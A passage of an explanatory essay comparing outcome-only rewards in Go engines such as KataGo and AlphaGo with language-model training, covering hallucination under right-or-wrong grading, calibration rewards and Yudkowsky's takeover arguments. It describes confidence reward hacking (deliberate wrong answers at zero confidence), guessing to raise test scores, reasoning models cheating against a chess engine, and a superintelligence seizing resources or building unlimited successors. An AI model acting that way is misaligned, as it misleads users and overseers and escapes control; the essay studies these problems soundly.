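According to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026), Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected move early on. He then changed his approach. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he opened the second game with a long corner sequence, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, to fill the board quickly and leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo counterattacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing.

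In the third game, Shin avoided large fights. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he started 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning. On the bell curve, those numbers correspond to a spread of 8 points, as in the examples above. At that deficit, KataGo's utility favors the gamble that gives up 4 points and doubles the spread. The gamble raises KataGo's chance of winning from 1% to 8%, which adds 0.139 to the win utility, while the score utility falls by only 0.038. Keeping positions simple was the right response to an opponent with this preference, and it resembles what the weaker side learns in KataGo's unequal self-play.

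The match is weak evidence about either correction. The reports don't mention whether the adjustment for handicap games was on. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. KataGo may also have misjudged the flying dagger, which was played in the opening of the second game. Its configuration file has an option to avoid the flying dagger because some networks misjudge it.

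## What does the case show about rewarding only results?

Go engines that learn only from wins and losses are a simple example of outcome-only reward, a training signal that depends only on the final result. Developers now train language models in a similar way. The model answers a question with a known answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

The Go case suggests that, in general, an outcome-only reward gives no guidance on choices that don't affect the result, a pass/fail threshold makes gambling worthwhile for whoever is failing, and one bit of information per game provides little to learn from. The evidence supports all three claims, but with limits.

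### What the result doesn't depend on

If two moves lead to a win equally often, they get the same reward on average, so training doesn't favor either. Pachi showed this effect in Nakamura and Ishida's endgame problems, where it often missed the best move once any move would win.

In a close game, the same reward tracks points well, because losing a few can change who wins. An engine plays through many close positions in self-play and learns that territory is valuable. Some of this carries over to games it is already winning, which may be why the assessors found no suboptimal move in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 wins.

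Language models show what can happen to a quality that the reward leaves out. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had no way to know the answer. They rewarded the model only for correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

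Damani and colleagues then had the trained model give a confidence level for each answer. They measured the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The model got 37% of the questions wrong, and its calibration error was 0.37. On six other sets of questions, it got 46% wrong, and the calibration error was 0.46. A model that always gave 100% confidence would produce the same numbers. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

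On the six other sets, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, so it got slightly worse. A quality that the reward ignores can change during training.

### Gambling below a threshold

In the bell-curve model, a Go player who is behind gains from a wider spread of results, and the same reasoning applies to an exam. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a blank earns nothing. A student has 58 points for certain and can only guess at the remaining questions, with a 30% chance of getting each one right. Guessing twice lowers the expected score by 0.8 points but gives the student a 9% chance of passing instead of none. A student who already has 70 points should leave the rest blank.

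The threshold makes a gamble worthwhile only if the gamble has a real chance of working. Many desperate moves in Go, probably including AlphaGo's late ones against Lee Sedol, had almost no chance. A losing engine looks for complications because of the threshold, but it often chooses poor ones because its estimates are wrong.

Tests for language models usually apply a pass-or-fail threshold to each question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading it still scores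 higher on average than "I don't know".

Declining to answer is like playing a quiet move in a lost position, because both are certain to fail. But the model has nothing like a safe lead, so to maximize its score it should guess on every uncertain question, however well it has done on the others.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

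p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. These are the expected scores for four levels of confidence:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | 30% confident | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

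(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

A model that knows its own chances should decline to answer wherever the table shows a negative number. But as in the exam example, the penalty removes the incentive to guess only if the goal is to maximize the total score. If a developer is slightly behind a rival and needs to beat its score, a few guesses with poor odds may still be worth making.

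The argument about grading explains why models keep guessing, but not where their false beliefs come from. Kalai and colleagues trace many of these beliefs to the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Better grading would encourage the model to admit that it doesn't know those birthdays.

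Another option is to reward the model for declining to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that use a search tool. The base reward for declining is one minus an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of success on that question, so it is higher for harder questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues also trained a version of their model that had to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Its reward was

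correct − (q − correct)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, the two are worth 0.75 and −0.25.

For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p* itself, and the expected reward is then *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The results were:

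| | Reward for correctness only | Reward that also scores confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing paragraphs: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets of questions: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after separate training: accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The new reward made the model's confidence far more accurate with little or no loss in correct answers. The new model also wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could have caused some of the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the old model and removing it from the new one. Adding it lowered the old model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it raised the new model's from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came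 from the reward.

The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions, where the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model could also give two contradictory answers and be highly confident in both.

Giving the confidence term too much weight can reward deliberate errors. Suppose the Brier score counts double, and the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it answers as well as it can and honestly states 30%, its expected reward is 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, its reward is 0. With this weight, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on every question where the model's chance is below 50%.

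Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They prove that the Brier score is safe only up to the weight Damani and colleagues used. In their experiments, some models trained with unsafe rewards learned to hack selected questions, while the safe rewards were resistant to it.

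Tan and colleagues also show that the safe rewards are closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. An examiner could pick a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 after the model states its confidence, and count the answer only if the confidence is above *t*. A right answer would then earn 2(1 − t) and a wrong one would lose 2t, so the ratio of loss to gain would be t/(1 − t), as in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The average over all thresholds is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Because this reward has no single pass mark, overstating confidence always adds more expected loss than expected gain.

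### One bit per game

A win or loss carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. When one side has a 99% chance of winning, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average. The final margin carries more, about 4 bits if it has a spread of 8 points and changes only in steps of two. A map of who owns each of the 361 points could carry up to 361 bits, but in practice it carries fewer because neighboring points usually belong to the same player and many are easy to predict.

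KataGo's network learns to predict the winner, the margin, and the owner of each point. To measure the benefit of the margin and ownership predictions, Wu left them out of a two-day training run. The resulting engine reached 1139 Elo, compared with 1329 for the full version. By the usual Elo formula, the full version would score about 75% against the reduced one. Without these predictions, the engine needed about 1.65 times as much training time to reach a given strength, the largest effect among the six components Wu tested this way.

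Wu explains the benefit using the example of a game lost because the network misjudged one region of the board. The result alone doesn't reveal which region, so the network needs many such games to learn this. A record of who owned each point shows the error directly. Wu suggests the same approach should help whenever a result is made up of smaller events the network can also predict.

The score utility depends on a predicted score, so the reduced run may also have lost that utility. If so, some of the difference comes from the change in reward. Either way, the experiment measured how fast the engine learned, not how many slack moves it played. A network can predict the margin very well while the search still maximizes only the chance of winning.

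Wu also got more game results from the same amount of computation by having KataGo search deeply on only a quarter of its self-play moves and play the rest quickly. Without this method, training took 1.37 times as long.

A game's result gives at most one bit of information, so learning from results takes many games, but it can work. AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games, so the results provided at most 4.9 million bits. The policy network got much more feedback than that, because it learned from the search at every move.

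A version of the same problem arises in training language models. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

A more detailed reward helps only if the training method preserves the details. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds t, using the penalty t/(1 − t). The model had behaved almost the same at every threshold. They found that the usual training method divides each group's rewards by their spread, which removes most of the difference between small and large penalties.

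For example, suppose four of eight answers are right. Right answers earn +1, and wrong answers earn −1 with a penalty of 1 or −9 with a penalty of 9. After subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, the rewards are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect on training. Without the division, the larger penalty would give +5 and −5.

He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties then made training unstable. They solved this by gradually scaling down all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't change which questions are worth answering, because the gain and the loss shrink by the same factor.

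The resulting 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer about 19% of questions when He and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, and about 49% when they raised it to 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On a test of obscure facts, its average shortfall was 38 percentage points, almost the same as for a model trained only on right and wrong answers. The new reward encouraged the model to decline when it was unsure, but the model often failed to recognize that it didn't know these facts.

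### Where the comparison with Go fails

A desperate move in Go is legal and serves the game's stated aim. Both players know that only the result counts, and a failed gamble harms nobody. A language model's guess can raise its test score, but it doesn't serve the person who asked, who may act on a false answer. The mistake is using the test score as a substitute for what people want from the model.

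A Go engine also can't break the rules, because its program offers it only legal moves. A language model with access to a computer has more options. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that some reasoning models cheated when told to beat a chess engine. Cheating is a different kind of failure from a slack or desperate move, which is still legal. The finding is also only indirect evidence about outcome-only reward, because it doesn't show which part of the models' training led them to cheat.

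Go also makes rewards easier to design, because its rules determine the winner from the margin, and the margin from who owns each point. A network that learns to predict margin and ownership is learning what decides the game. Most tasks for language models have no such measure. A program that passes nine of ten tests may still be useless, and a proof with one false step may not be repairable. Rewarding a model for partial success could teach it to produce work that looks nearly right.

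Confidence scores measure how accurately a model estimates its chance of being right, not how close a wrong answer came to being right, and calculating them still requires knowing the correct answer. Even in Go, where the points margin shows exactly how close a game was, a network trained only to maximize points played poorly.

### Would a powerful optimizer leave spare resources alone?

AlphaGo's slack play also appears in arguments about much more capable AI. During the match with Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) used AlphaGo in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* to illustrate how a strong optimizer can drop things that people assume are part of the goal. Human players try to build a visible lead because it usually helps them win, but AlphaGo, he wrote, "doesn't care how many points it wins by".

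Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that people who saw such moves as mistakes were probably wrong. After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added that the loss at least partly invalidated the article. The close games might reflect a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than play too strong for people to understand.

Eight years later, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He put Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The AI would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but he thought it wouldn't give up even that much for a goal it didn't have.

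This assumes that the AI would try to get all the energy it could. Yudkowsky supports the assumption with the example of Stockfish, which plays hard for every pawn. He writes that a version that gave up a pawn or two once a win was certain is possible, but would not be simpler to build.

Several commenters on the article disagreed, arguing that a program that doesn't press its advantage can be simpler to build than one that does. One described the points AlphaGo gave away at the end of games against itself. Another mentioned HexHex, a similar program for Hex, and KataGo's tendency to pass when it seemed to be ahead.

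AlphaGo is a good counterexample to the claim about simplicity. Nobody programmed it to give points away, and KataGo needed an extra term in its utility to prevent this. Stockfish keeps pressing partly because its evaluation continues to rise after the win is certain. KataGo's passing is a weaker example, because giving up points in the adversarial games made it lose.

But AlphaGo's slack play doesn't show that a powerful optimizer would leave anything for others. When a point doesn't affect its chance of winning, an engine may just as easily take the point as leave it. If the point makes a win even slightly more likely, an engine with accurate estimates will take it. Real engines often miss such small gains because their estimates contain errors, so a more accurate engine would give up fewer points in these positions.

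A game of Go also ends, and once a win is certain, extra points cannot improve it. An AI acting in the world may never reach a point where more resources stop helping. Yudkowsky expects that at least one part of its goals would always benefit from a little more energy. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep gathering resources to protect what it had achieved. Whether it would leave anything alone depends on its goals and on how much certainty it needs, and Go engines provide no evidence about either.

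Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that aims only for a "good enough" result might build a successor that maximizes without limit, because the successor would meet the modest goal too. Go engines can't be used to test this, since they can't redesign themselves or build other engines.

He expects commercial pressure to work in the same direction, because companies would replace an easygoing AI with one that tries harder and earns more. A commenter replied that businesses would rather buy a system that explains why a task isn't feasible than one that completes it by unacceptable means. The commenter also expected systems limited to reasonable methods to be almost as effective as those that pursue a goal at any cost.
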